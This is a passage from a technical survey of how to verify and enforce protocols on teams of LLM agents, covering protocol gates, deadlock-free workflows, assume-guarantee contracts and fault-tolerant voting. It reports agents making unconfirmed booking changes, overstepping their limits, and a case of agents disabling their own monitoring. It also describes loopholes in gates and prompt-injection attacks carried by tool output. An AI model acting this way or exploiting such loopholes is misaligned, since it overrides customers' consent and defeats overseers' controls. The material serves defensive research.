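S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, s₀ is the initial state and F is the set of final states. δ(s, a) is the set of states that action a may lead to from state s. In state s, the gate offers the model the actions a for which δ(s, a) is defined.

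An agent that handles refunds might have these steps:

- start → verified or denied, when the agent checks the customer's identity
- verified → awaiting approval, when the agent proposes a refund
- awaiting approval → refunded or denied, when a person decides

The identity check determines which of the two states follows. The model can request the last step, but only a person can perform it.

The library accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions. There is at least one final state, final states allow no actions, every action leads to a state, the agent can reach every state from the start, and it can reach a final state from every state. The last condition rules out dead ends but does not guarantee progress. It requires only that a path to a final state exists, so the agent can still get stuck if the person who has to approve the refund never replies.

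Concordat also limits how many tokens and tool calls an agent may use. An agent that hands work to another must give up part of its own budget, so the two can't use the same allowance twice. Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its budget by handing work over. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version, but a gate can have bugs like this one, and a proof about the template does not cover them.

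### Checking inheritance

In Python, a subclass keeps the methods of its parent class and can add new ones. Suppose a subclass of the refund agent adds a tool called instant refund, which leads straight from start to refunded. The tool would bypass both the identity check and the approval.

Concordat detects such shortcuts by searching through pairs (q, K). Here q is a state of the subclass, and K is the set of states that the parent class could be in after the same actions, ignoring any actions that the parent doesn't have. The search follows these rules:

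1. It starts with q in the subclass's initial state and K containing only the parent's initial state.
2. An action that the parent also has moves the states in K along the parent's steps. If no state in K allows the action, the library rejects the subclass.
3. A new action leaves K unchanged.
4. If q is now a state that the parent also has, q must be in K. If it is not, the library rejects the subclass. If it is, K shrinks to {q}.

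Instant refund is a new action, so K is still {start} when the subclass reaches refunded. Since refunded is not in K, the library rejects the subclass as soon as the programmer defines it. By contrast, a subclass could add a step after the identity check that looks up the customer's past orders. K would stay at {verified}, from which the parent allows the agent to propose a refund. The library also requires every human decision in the parent to remain a human decision in the subclass.

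The check compares the names of actions and states, not what the actions do. Under these rules, a subclass could add a tool that sends the customer a gift card and leaves the agent in the start state. K would stay {start} and the check would succeed, even though the agent had given away money without approval.

### An airline test under pressure

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with booking tools talks to a customer played by another language model. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe each change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent has this rule in its prompt and can use every tool at any time. The Concordat agent has a gate with two states. The agent can only look things up in the chatting state but can also change bookings in the confirmed state. A customer message that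 contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the gate to confirmed, and any other message moves it back to chatting.

The simulated customers normally cooperate. When they did, with Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard agent made every change directly after the customer said yes, and both agents passed 44 of the 50 tasks. Sikaroudi therefore told the customers to resist the first request for confirmation with a reply like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

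| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | With gate | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | With gate | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three runs of the tasks, leaving out attempts that failed because of a usage limit. In the first run, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, but τ-bench gave eight of them full marks because the bookings ended up as expected. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed most of the violations.

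The gated agent could only score zero, because the gate and the metric use the same definition of a yes. Sikaroudi points out that the evidence is instead the standard agent's violations and the finding that the gate did not significantly reduce task success. For 49 of the unconfirmed changes, Sikaroudi read the customer message that came just before the change. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two had said "go ahead".

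With Haiku, the gated agent passed seven fewer tasks than the standard agent, which could be chance (p = 0.17). Of the 13 tasks that only the standard agent passed, 11 ended with the gated agent transferring the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and ask again. With these instructions and GPT-4.1, the gated agent passed two more tasks than the standard one. Because the model and the instructions changed together, the test can't show which made the difference.

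Checking for a keyword is also a crude test of consent, because it accepts "yes, but not that one". As Sikaroudi describes the gate, a single yes unlocks every tool that changes bookings until the customer's next message. The agent could therefore describe one change, get a yes and make a different one, or make several. The approver in the earlier example had the same problem, because two workers could merge on one approval. To prevent this, the gate could store the proposed change and accept only a call with those exact details. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use.

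### Safety and task completion

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from tests of two small open-weight models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. A checker compared each proposed action with the policy before the action took effect, and the agent could revise a rejected action. The checker caught 94.1% of one model's unsafe proposals on the retail tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

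It would be easy to conclude that blocking unsafe actions prevents agents from finishing their work, but the results without the checker do not support this:

| Model | Tasks | Completed: no checker | Completed: with checker | Completed safely: no checker | Completed safely: with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
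| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Agents completed almost no tasks safely even when nothing blocked them, and the checker changed their overall success rate by less than four percentage points. Its main drawback was extra computation, since the versions with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The checker was also weaker than a protocol gate. It was another call to the same language model, so it could misjudge an action. After three rejections in a row, the system let the action through, though this happened in only 28 of 1,980 episodes.

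Most violations in the retail tasks came from invented details. In one case, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. A gate that controls only the order of calls would not have stopped this lookup, because looking up a customer is a permitted first step. Sah and colleagues propose also rejecting any identifier that has not already appeared in the session's records. Ordinary code can perform this check, but they did not test it.

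*Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that the 94% finding comes from a single study and needs replication. The survey calls runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement but says its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

Newer results are better. In *XFlow*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) compile a readable protocol document into a program that controls the agents. An agent's output becomes shared data only after the program has checked its format and source and obtained any approval the protocol requires. The researchers tested two models in three domains on a later version of τ-bench, measuring how often agents both completed a task and followed the policy. With XFlow, this rate rose in five of the six combinations of model and domain and stayed the same in the sixth. The resulting rates ranged from 46.3% to 100%. The largest increase was from 63.1% to 100%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash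 on telecom tasks. Overall task success changed by between −2.3 and +4.1 percentage points.

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, so size alone does not explain the difference from the earlier study. The two studies define violations differently, and the agents in the XFlow study already complied in 64% to 97% of tasks without enforcement. Together with the airline test, these results suggest that a gate need not make agents much less useful if they can already follow the policy.

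### Legal messages and other channels

A gate can require an agent to send a bid before a deadline, but it can't ensure that the bid is honest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran sealed-bid auctions under rules that make honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 trials, while another did so in only 3.3%. The item still went to the right bidder every time. Both models followed the same protocol, so a proof based on the protocol alone could not establish that bids are honest.

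The same applies to a message that contains a password or a false report that the tests have passed. If the gate checks only a message's type, the template must allow any content. A property that depends on the content then needs a further check, such as a password filter or a signed result from the test server.

The gate also controls only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the airline agent can run commands on a computer where the database password is stored. It can then change a booking without using the booking tools, and the gate's record will be wrong from then on. One solution is to give the password only to the gate, so that the database refuses every other request.

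An agent must not be able to alter the gate either. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The gate should therefore run in a separate process or on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use. A gate built as a library inside the agent's program offers less protection if one of the agent's tools can run arbitrary code there.

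### One workflow for a whole team

Concordat's protocol describes a single agent's session. ZipperGen, which Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, starts from the whole team. The developer writes one global workflow, and ZipperGen derives a local program for each participant from it, a process known as projection. Workflows have four main building blocks:

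- act A: y = f(x) means that participant A computes y from x.
- msg A(x) → B(y) means that A sends x, and B receives it as y.
- if c@B means that B alone decides which of two branches the team follows.
- while c@B means that B alone decides whether the team repeats a loop.

The function f can be a language model, a tool or a person. ZipperGen specifies the types of f's inputs and outputs, but not their values. A language model may therefore return any answer of the right type, much as a nondeterministic template allows any legal step.

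In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If so, a reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the same orchestrator, which then writes a summary. If the executor is faster than the reviewer, an orchestrator that takes the first message to arrive would handle the result before the critique, which the workflow does not allow. If it always waited for a critique, it would wait forever whenever the planner skipped the review.

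ZipperGen solves this with control messages. Whenever a participant makes a decision, its local program sends the chosen branch to every participant with a part in either branch. The orchestrator then waits for a critique only if the chosen branch includes one. Some workflows need these messages. For example, suppose A repeats a loop until a private coin toss comes up tails, and B must take one step in each round. B can't determine when to stop unless A sends it the result.

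Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs are free of deadlock, in the following sense:

for every partial run M, there is a complete run M′ that extends M

The proof works by induction on the structure of the workflow and was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It holds regardless of what the language models answer. But like Concordat's condition on final states, it shows only that the team can finish, not that it will. The theory covers only workflows whose loops end, and it does not address fair scheduling. Model calls that never return are left for future work.

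A language model can also write the workflow while the system is running. In a small test, GPT-4.1 wrote ten workflows that each divided an arithmetic problem among three calculators. ZipperGen accepted all ten at the first attempt and ran them, but only six gave the right answer. The deadlock proof applied to all ten because it covers only coordination, not whether the arithmetic is correct.

Each workflow has a fixed, finite set of named participants. The language can't express "every worker, however many there are", and no participant can join a run that has already started. ZipperGen therefore doesn't by itself verify a population of arbitrary size, though it comes close for deadlock. By the theorem, every well-typed workflow is free of deadlock, so if a developer writes a program that produces a well-typed workflow for any given n, none of those workflows can deadlock. Other properties,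 such as mutual exclusion, would still need a proof for each n or a general argument.

### Session types, incentives and delayed information

ZipperGen is closely related to session types, which describe the order of messages in a conversation. In multiparty session types, a global protocol likewise determines a local type for each participant, and a type checker can verify that each participant's program follows its local type. A language model cannot be checked this way, because its behaviour is not written as a program that a type checker could analyse. A gate or a local program has to enforce the message order while the model runs.

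Session types also define when one participant can safely replace another, and Concordat's inheritance check tests for something similar. Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026), in *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, point out that whether a replacement is safe is undecidable in general when messages can be delayed. Their main example has n clients training a shared model, but they work out the details for two clients.

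These approaches don't explain why an agent would take part in a protocol. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) adds the agents' choices and preferences to the protocol. In its bookseller example, the protocol specifies that the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or declines, and it also records that the buyer values the book's quality. This turns the protocol into a game, so a solver can estimate what each side will do. These estimates could help predict which legal steps agents will choose, something a nondeterministic template can't do. *Pact* is still preliminary and doesn't yet include a proof that the translation into games is correct.

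A distributed gate may also have outdated information. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions about past events. For example, an agent may merge a code change only if the latest test report it knows of is a pass for that same version. An agent knows of an event only if a chain of messages and local steps leads from that event to its decision. If the tests have just failed but the report is still on its way, an earlier pass for that version still satisfies the condition, and the agent merges the code.

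Bollig proved in Lean that the monitor evaluates these conditions correctly. To evaluate them, the monitor keeps a counter for each participant, which records how many of that participant's events the agent knows of. The monitor's memory therefore grows with the number of participants, and the counters have no upper limit.

### Joining a gate to a cutoff theorem

If a gate checks only one agent's state, no cutoff theorem is necessary. If the gate rules out unapproved changes in any single session, it rules them out in a thousand sessions too. A cutoff becomes useful for claims about how agents affect each other, such as that no two agents ever change seats on the same flight at once. To enforce a claim like that, the gate also has to check the other agents' states.

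The airline protocol can be extended to do this. All agents that handle one flight follow these steps:

- chatting → confirmed, when the customer says yes
- confirmed → chatting, when the customer says anything else
- confirmed → writing, if every other agent is chatting or confirmed
- writing → chatting, when the change is complete

This protocol is the repository lock with new names and one extra step. Its only guard on other agents is an "every" guard that includes the initial state, and the claim is about two agents, so the cutoff is three. A search of three copies finds 20 reachable combinations of states, none with two agents writing. The result therefore holds for any number of agents, whatever models they use. The protocol also limits each yes to one change, because the agent returns to chatting afterwards.

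The proof applies only if the gate checks the guard and records the new state in a single step. If the gate checks that nobody is writing and updates its record a moment later, two agents can both pass the check before either update appears. An accurate template would then need a fourth state, "checked", and a search with two copies would find two agents writing at once. Bollig's monitor could not evaluate this guard safely from its past events alone, because another agent may have started writing without that event having reached the monitor, so the agents need a shared gate or a lock.

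The gate's guards must also meet the theorem's conditions, so they can't name particular agents, and the gate can't use both "some" and "every" guards. ZipperGen does not meet these conditions, because its participants have names. Its message queues also have no size limit, so its systems are not finite-state.

The gate's memory can be a problem too. In the theorem, a shared gate can be the single process A, which may be large but must be the same for every n. A gate that keeps a queue of waiting agents does not qualify, because the queue grows with the number of agents. For safety properties, we can leave the queue out of the template, because it only sets the order of waiting agents and the template already allows any of them to go next. Leaving out Bollig's counters would be harder, because they help determine whether a step is legal.

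Liveness also requires a timer and a fair choice among the waiting agents, as with the expiring lock. If the gate uses the queue to choose fairly, the proof has to include the queue or replace it with a fairness assumption shown to hold.

Finally, the agents may follow different protocols, as long as the list of protocols is finite and known in advance. Concordat's inheritance check could keep this list short, because many subclasses can share their parent's template. But the check does not address how guards should treat states that a subclass adds. If a subclass adds a state in the middle of writing, such as a pause to look up a fare, the gate must still count the agent as writing. Otherwise a second agent could start changing the same flight.

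## Assume-guarantee contracts between agents that differ

Templates and protocol gates make different agents look the same at the interface. With assume-guarantee contracts, agents can differ even there, because a proof about the whole system uses only each agent's contract.

### Meeting a contract

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a record of everything that happens at a component's interface during a run. The assumption A contains the behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component relies on. The guarantee G contains the behaviours in which the component does its own part. A component M with possible behaviours ⟦M⟧ meets the contract if

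⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where Ā is everything outside A. In other words, the guarantee holds in every run in which the assumption holds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service reports valid limits, and the guarantee is that no refund exceeds the limit. If the service reports a limit that is too high and the agent pays too much as a result, the agent has still met its contract.

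If no environment can satisfy a contract's assumption A, every component meets the contract, so the contract is useless. Xiao and colleagues therefore check that some environment can satisfy A and that some component can meet the contract.

Contracts are easiest to combine when agents work in sequence. Suppose a researcher agent guarantees that every source it passes on exists. A writer agent assumes this and guarantees that every quotation in its draft matches one of those sources. If both meet their contracts, every quotation in the draft comes from a real source, whatever models the agents run on. After an update to the writer, only the writer needs to be checked against its contract again.

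### Promises that depend on each other

Agents in a team often depend on each other. Suppose that agent 1 promises never to publish the team's password, provided that agent 2 never does, and agent 2 makes the same promise in return. These contracts don't guarantee that the password stays secret. If both agents publish it, both assumptions are false, so by the definition above both agents have met their contracts.

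To fix this, the contract can require each agent to keep its promise at a given step if the other has kept its own at every earlier step. At the first step where either agent publishes the password, both promises have held until then, so any agent that publishes it breaks its contract. Therefore, if both agents meet their contracts, neither ever publishes the password.

The argument works for safety but not for liveness, because there is no first step at which a liveness property is violated. For example, agent 1 must eventually send its report if agent 2 eventually sends a review, and agent 2 must eventually send its review if agent 1 eventually sends the report. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts at any step.

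Namjoshi and Trefler use a rule for safety that builds in this counting of steps. Two agents are neighbours if they share a resource, such as a file. Each agent n has a local invariant θₙ, a claim about its own state and the resources it shares. The rule has three conditions:

- Init: θₙ holds at the start.
- Step: if θₙ holds and agent n takes a step, θₙ still holds.
- Non-interference: if θₙ and θₘ both hold and a neighbour m takes a step, θₙ still holds.

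If every agent satisfies these conditions, all the invariants hold forever. To see why, suppose they all hold now and agent 5 moves. Agent 5's invariant still holds by Step, and its neighbours' invariants still hold by Non-interference. All other agents' invariants still hold because those agents share nothing with agent 5, so its move changes nothing for them.

As an example, take agents in a ring, where each pair of neighbours shares a file that exactly one of them holds. An agent may start editing only when it holds both its files, must keep both until it stops, and may pass on only a file that it holds. The invariant is

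θₙ: if agent n is editing, it holds both its files

No agent is editing at the start, so Init holds. Step holds because an agent needs both files to start and keeps them while editing. Non-interference holds because a neighbour can't pass on a file that agent n holds. All the invariants are therefore always true. Since each file has only one holder, two neighbours never edit at once.

Unlike the flooding argument, this proof never requires one agent to repeat another's steps. One agent may be a frontier model with years of notes, another a small open-weight model, and a third a simple script. Each only has to follow the rules for passing files, which a protocol gate can enforce.

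### Finitely many kinds of agent and neighbourhood

For a ring of 1,000 agents that all have different contracts, the rule requires 1,000 Init checks, 1,000 Step checks and 2,000 Non-interference checks. A proof for every n would need infinitely many, unless the contracts come from a finite list. With three kinds of contract, any of which may sit next to any other, the number is

3 + 3 + 3 · 3 · 2 = 24

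The last term has one Non-interference check for each pair of kinds on each side. These 24 checks cover rings of every size, with the agents in any order.

This count assumes that someone has already written a suitable invariant for each kind. If the agents have finitely many states, a program can instead compute the strongest invariants, in time polynomial in the size of the local state spaces. Namjoshi and Trefler use local symmetry to reduce this work. They call two agents balanced if their neighbourhoods match and their corresponding neighbours are also balanced. Balanced agents have the same strongest invariant apart from the labels, and satisfy the same local properties, including liveness. The program therefore needs to examine only one representative of each class of balanced agents.

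A system with few kinds of agent can still have many classes. If writers and reviewers sit in a random order around a ring, two writers may have matching neighbours but different neighbours two places away, so they are not balanced. The number of classes can keep growing as the ring gets larger.

Namjoshi and Trefler avoid this by building networks from a finite set of tiles. A tile fixes the type of an agent and the type of its neighbour in each direction, such as north, south, east and west on a grid that wraps around at the edges. They prove that the number of classes is at most the number of tiles, however large the network is. For rings in which half the processes are red and half are black, two representatives cover every even size.

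The saving can be very large. A model of 100 identical agents with ten local states each has about 4 × 10¹² combinations, even if it records only how many agents are in each state. If each agent has two neighbours, a local check covers roughly 10² = 100 combinations. However, the number of neighbours must stay fixed as the team grows. If every member can message every other through a separate channel, each new member enlarges everyone's neighbourhood.

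These symmetry results do not need agents to have finitely many states, so they also apply to agents with unlimited memory. For such agents, a program may be unable to compute the invariants, and a person would then have to supply them.

### Outward-facing interaction

A local check uses only the invariants of an agent's neighbours, so it may allow for interference that never happens. In its simplest form, the repository lock is a shared variable that is either free or taken. A natural invariant is that the lock is taken whenever agent n is editing, but this fails the Non-interference check. If agents n and m are both editing and the lock is taken, both invariants hold. When m finishes and frees the lock, n is still editing, which breaks n's invariant.

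This is a false alarm, because two agents never edit at the same time. Ruling it out requires a claim about pairs of agents, as in Sánchez and Sánchez's method. Namjoshi and Trefler consider the neighbourhood of one process at a time and leave open a full theory of local symmetry for groups of processes.

The problem arises because the lock variable doesn't show which agent may free it. That depends on which agent is editing, and this information is private. In the ring, by contrast, whether an agent can pass on a file depends on who holds it, which both neighbours can see. Namjoshi and Trefler call this kind of interaction outward-facing. Roughly, this means that if two private states of an agent look the same to a neighbour, the agent must be able to make the same changes to their shared resources from either state, possibly after some private steps.

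If all interactions are outward-facing and scheduling is fair, a local property holds in the whole system exactly when it holds in the local model. Otherwise, a local claim about all runs that holds in the local model still holds in the whole system, but a failure in the local model may be a false alarm.

For an AI agent, this means that no context, memory or set of weights may remove an option at the interface. An agent that holds a file must be able to finish what it is doing and pass the file on, whether it is planning, waiting for its other file or editing. An agent that has read "never give up this file" and always obeys violates the condition. The harness could restore the option with a timer that ends the edit and passes the file on, like the timer on the expiring lock.

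Liveness depends on agents eventually passing things on, and being able to do so does not ensure that they will. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that every waiting process in a ring eventually gets to use a single token. They show that there is always exactly one token and that whichever process holds it eventually passes it to the right. Unlike the guarantees for the report and the review, these do not form a circle, because the chain starts with the process that holds the token now.

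### Contracts on tool calls

ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) checks contracts while an agent runs. A contract combines yes-or-no tests on tool calls with words such as "always" and "eventually". One contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call. It translates the contract's assumption and guarantee into separate finite automata, so it can report whether the agent or its environment caused a failure.

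A promise such as "send a confirmation after each refund" can't be broken until the session ends. ContrAgent keeps it pending, reminds the agent about it at the end, and records a violation if the agent never sends the confirmation.

The main test used customer-service tasks in seven domains, some of which the written procedures allowed and some of which they forbade. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

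| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% for the prompt but stayed at 98% for ContrAgent. The researchers built the contracts from the same formal procedures that define the benchmark, so the test measures how well ContrAgent enforces a correct contract. It does not show how hard it is to write one for a less precise policy.

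Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks in which text from a tool tried to redirect an agent. Across 22 models, the contracts would have reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the agent only gave a false answer. This gap would matter between agents, since a false answer alone may mislead another agent.

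ContrAgent monitors the guarantee for one agent at a time and treats other agents' actions as part of the environment. A contract can include assumptions about those actions, but ContrAgent does not prove that the assumptions hold. It does check whether a collection of contracts can all hold at once, and Xiao and colleagues describe the framework as a first step toward composing contracts.

In October 2026, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, went further by requiring the agent to attach a mathematical proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then runs the tool. If C is the contract's constraint, the agent must show that

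for every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C: the call is allowed from s, and every state s′ that can occur during the call satisfies C

In their example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. After booking a hotel for 900 euros, the agent could not book another for 1,200, because no valid proof exists that the total of 2,100 is within the budget. An email that tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere fails for the same reason, even if the Airlock does not detect that it is an attack.

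The world may change while the agent writes its proof, so the proof also has to cover a stated number of routine steps that the Airlock may take in the meantime.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every instant for any agent, including a hostile one. The proof assumes that the agent can't act outside the Airlock and that the tool models include everything the tools can do. It covers one agent under one contract.

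With two agents, the models of the tools would also have to cover what the other agent may do. Suppose two agents share an account containing 3,000 euros, each has a budget of 2,000, and the account must never be overdrawn. If agent 1 must allow for agent 2 spending its full budget at any moment, it can prove its own payments safe only up to a total of 1,000 euros. It could safely spend more if agent 2 promised to spend less.

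### Contracts for learning teams

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how to use such promises safely. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose either number.

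The agents in this work, from June 2026, learn by trial and error. A shield around each one blocks the actions that its current contract forbids. Before training starts, a program checks all the agents' promises together, in two parts. The promises must jointly imply the safety property. There must also be a set W of states, containing the initial state, with this property:

in every state of W, no promise is broken, and each agent has a non-empty list of allowed actions such that every combination of choices from the lists leads back into W

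The program finds W by starting with all states and repeatedly removing those that fail the condition. If the initial state remains, the agents never leave W, so they can rely on each other's promises even though they are circular. In the small example, the lists are {0, 1} for agent 1 and {0} for agent 2.

In one of the test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through. The runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. A shield has to keep the runner out of the doors altogether unless the other two promise to stay on their plates. In three of the six environments, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen safety property.

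The guarantee is proved, and holds throughout training, because the shields restrict the agents' actions however their policies change. New contracts take effect only between episodes. But the proof covers a fixed number of agents, three in the door example and two in a warehouse task, and it needs an accurate finite model of the environment. The state the program examines includes a component for each agent's promise, so it grows with the number of agents. The program also has to search for suitable contracts, and in the largest cases it considered up to 12,001 combinations and certified up to 390.

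Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, use contracts to divide work among agents with different abilities. In their main example, a king, a knight and a rook move as they do in chess and press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. A contract specifies a subtask, such as pressing the blue plate, a time limit and a required probability of success. Any piece that meets the contract can take the subtask.

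Early in training, the king pressed one plate in only 1% of attempts and reached the throne in 55%. The algorithm switched to another route through the maze and tried different pieces on its subtasks. By the end, the six subtasks on that route had estimated success rates between 98% and 100%. Multiplying these rates gives about 96% for the whole route. The multiplication is valid even if the subtasks aren't independent, as long as each rate holds from every position where the subtask may start.

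Klukas and Neary prove that if the parts of a team meet their contracts, the combined team meets the combined contract. They only estimate, from trial runs, how often each part meets its contract, and they note that the true rates may be lower. On three other tasks, with five rounds of training each, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation run.

The composition result also assumes that only one subtask runs at a time and that idle agents do not interfere. This makes it risky to apply to language-model teams, where several agents usually work at once. An agent's success rate may also be lower in a team than when it works alone, as Srinivasan and colleagues found when they compared single agents with teams.

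### When each agent meets its contract only most of the time

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that contracts for language-model agents should specify probabilities. A model's output varies from call to call, sensors are noisy, and an agent sees only part of its environment, so a contract can rarely guarantee a whole system's behavior with certainty. They propose three layers of checks for a single agent. The first compares its plan with the user's intentions and the rules, the second checks that the agent may operate in the current situation, and the third controls its actions as it carries them out.

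If the layers meet their contracts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do is at least

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2)

Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%. The formula does not assume independence. Extending it to 100 agents at 99% each gives 99 − 99 = 0, which says nothing. The result depends on how the agents' failures are related:

| How the failures are related | At least one of 100 fails | All 100 fail |
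|---|---|---|
| No two agents fail together | 100% | 0% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| All fail together | 1% | 1% |

If one agent leaking a password is enough to cause a disaster, it is better for failures to coincide, because disasters are then rarer. Coinciding failures are much worse when the agents are meant to catch each other's mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of bugs will together miss 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same bugs.

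Agents with the same weights are likely to fail together. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 test, all 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, so any error there would have appeared in every answer. Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same bug, and some groups divided requests between two services less well when every member received the same random number. These results show that agents' choices can be strongly correlated, but they don't provide a failure correlation that a contract could use. Agents with different contexts may also be less alike.

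Bensalem and colleagues make the same argument about layers that share one model. A misleading prompt or an unfamiliar situation could make all of them fail at once. They expect different models to help only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer processes the same plan. They do not measure how correlated the layers' failures are. Extending the approach to several agents is an open problem, and a solution would have to account for the correlation between agents that share infrastructure.

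The chain rule gives an exact answer without assuming independence:

P(all hold) = P(1 holds) · P(2 holds, given 1) · P(3 holds, given 1 and 2)

To use it, someone has to measure each part in runs where the earlier parts have met their guarantees. This is difficult because each step of a run depends on the previous ones, so the steps are not independent samples. Bensalem and colleagues add that a new version of the model requires new measurements, even though the contracts can stay the same.

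If nothing is known about how the agents' failures are correlated, keeping the chance of any failure among 100 agents below 1% requires each agent to fail at most 0.01% of the time. Establishing this for one agent with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent test runs without a failure.

Worst-case proofs don't need to assume that agents act independently, because they cover every combination of choices, including the one where all the agents make the same mistake at once. But the software that enforces the contracts can cause correlated failures. If all the agents use the same faulty gate, it may let all their violations through at the same time.

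### Proofs that allow for failed agents

If failures are independent, some agent in a large enough group will almost certainly fail, as with the robots' unreliable sensors. A useful guarantee for every n must therefore hold even when some agents break their contracts. In *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*, Eichler and Jacobs (November 2026) prove such guarantees for any number of participants. They consider algorithms in which fewer than a third of the participants may be faulty and do anything.

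Weak consensus is a simple case. Each of n participants sends a vote of 0 or 1 to all the others. The algorithm must tolerate up to t faults, where n > 3t. A participant accepts a value if it receives at least n − t votes for it. Otherwise it accepts neither. The safety property is that no two correct participants accept different values.

Suppose that f participants are actually faulty, with f ≤ t, and that one correct participant accepts 0 while another accepts 1. At most f of the votes for each value came from faulty participants, so at least n − t − f correct participants voted for 0 and as many for 1. There are only n − f correct participants and each votes once, so

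2(n − t − f) ≤ n − f

which gives n ≤ 2t + f ≤ 3t and contradicts n > 3t.

Larger algorithms use weak consensus as a building block. Eichler and Jacobs verify it and then replace it with an abstraction in which all participants move from their votes to their results in a single joint step. The abstraction works like a contract for the whole block, because it specifies which results are possible for given votes. A solver checks that the abstraction includes every result the original can produce. Eichler and Jacobs then verify the next algorithm with the abstraction in place of the original.

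The full model of their largest example, king consensus, has 13 local states and takes 41 seconds to check. The final abstraction has four local states and takes 0.03 seconds, but that time excludes checking the earlier blocks and their abstractions. Based on the published times, verifying all three algorithms in sequence this way takes about six seconds, which is still a clear improvement.

People have to design the abstractions by hand, and the question is undecidable unless the number of joint steps has a fixed limit. The correct participants also share one template, although the template can include conditions on numbers of votes, which the guards in the cutoff theorems cannot express. A group of AI agents could use such an algorithm if ordinary code sent and counted the votes and the language models only chose their own initial votes. An agent that bypassed this code would count as faulty.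 The proof does not rule out the group agreeing on a wrong answer, because an agent can vote for one without counting as faulty.

With 100 agents, weak consensus tolerates up to 33 faults. If each agent independently breaks the protocol 1% of the time, the probability that more than 33 break it at once is below 10⁻⁴¹. If they all break it together, that probability is 1%.
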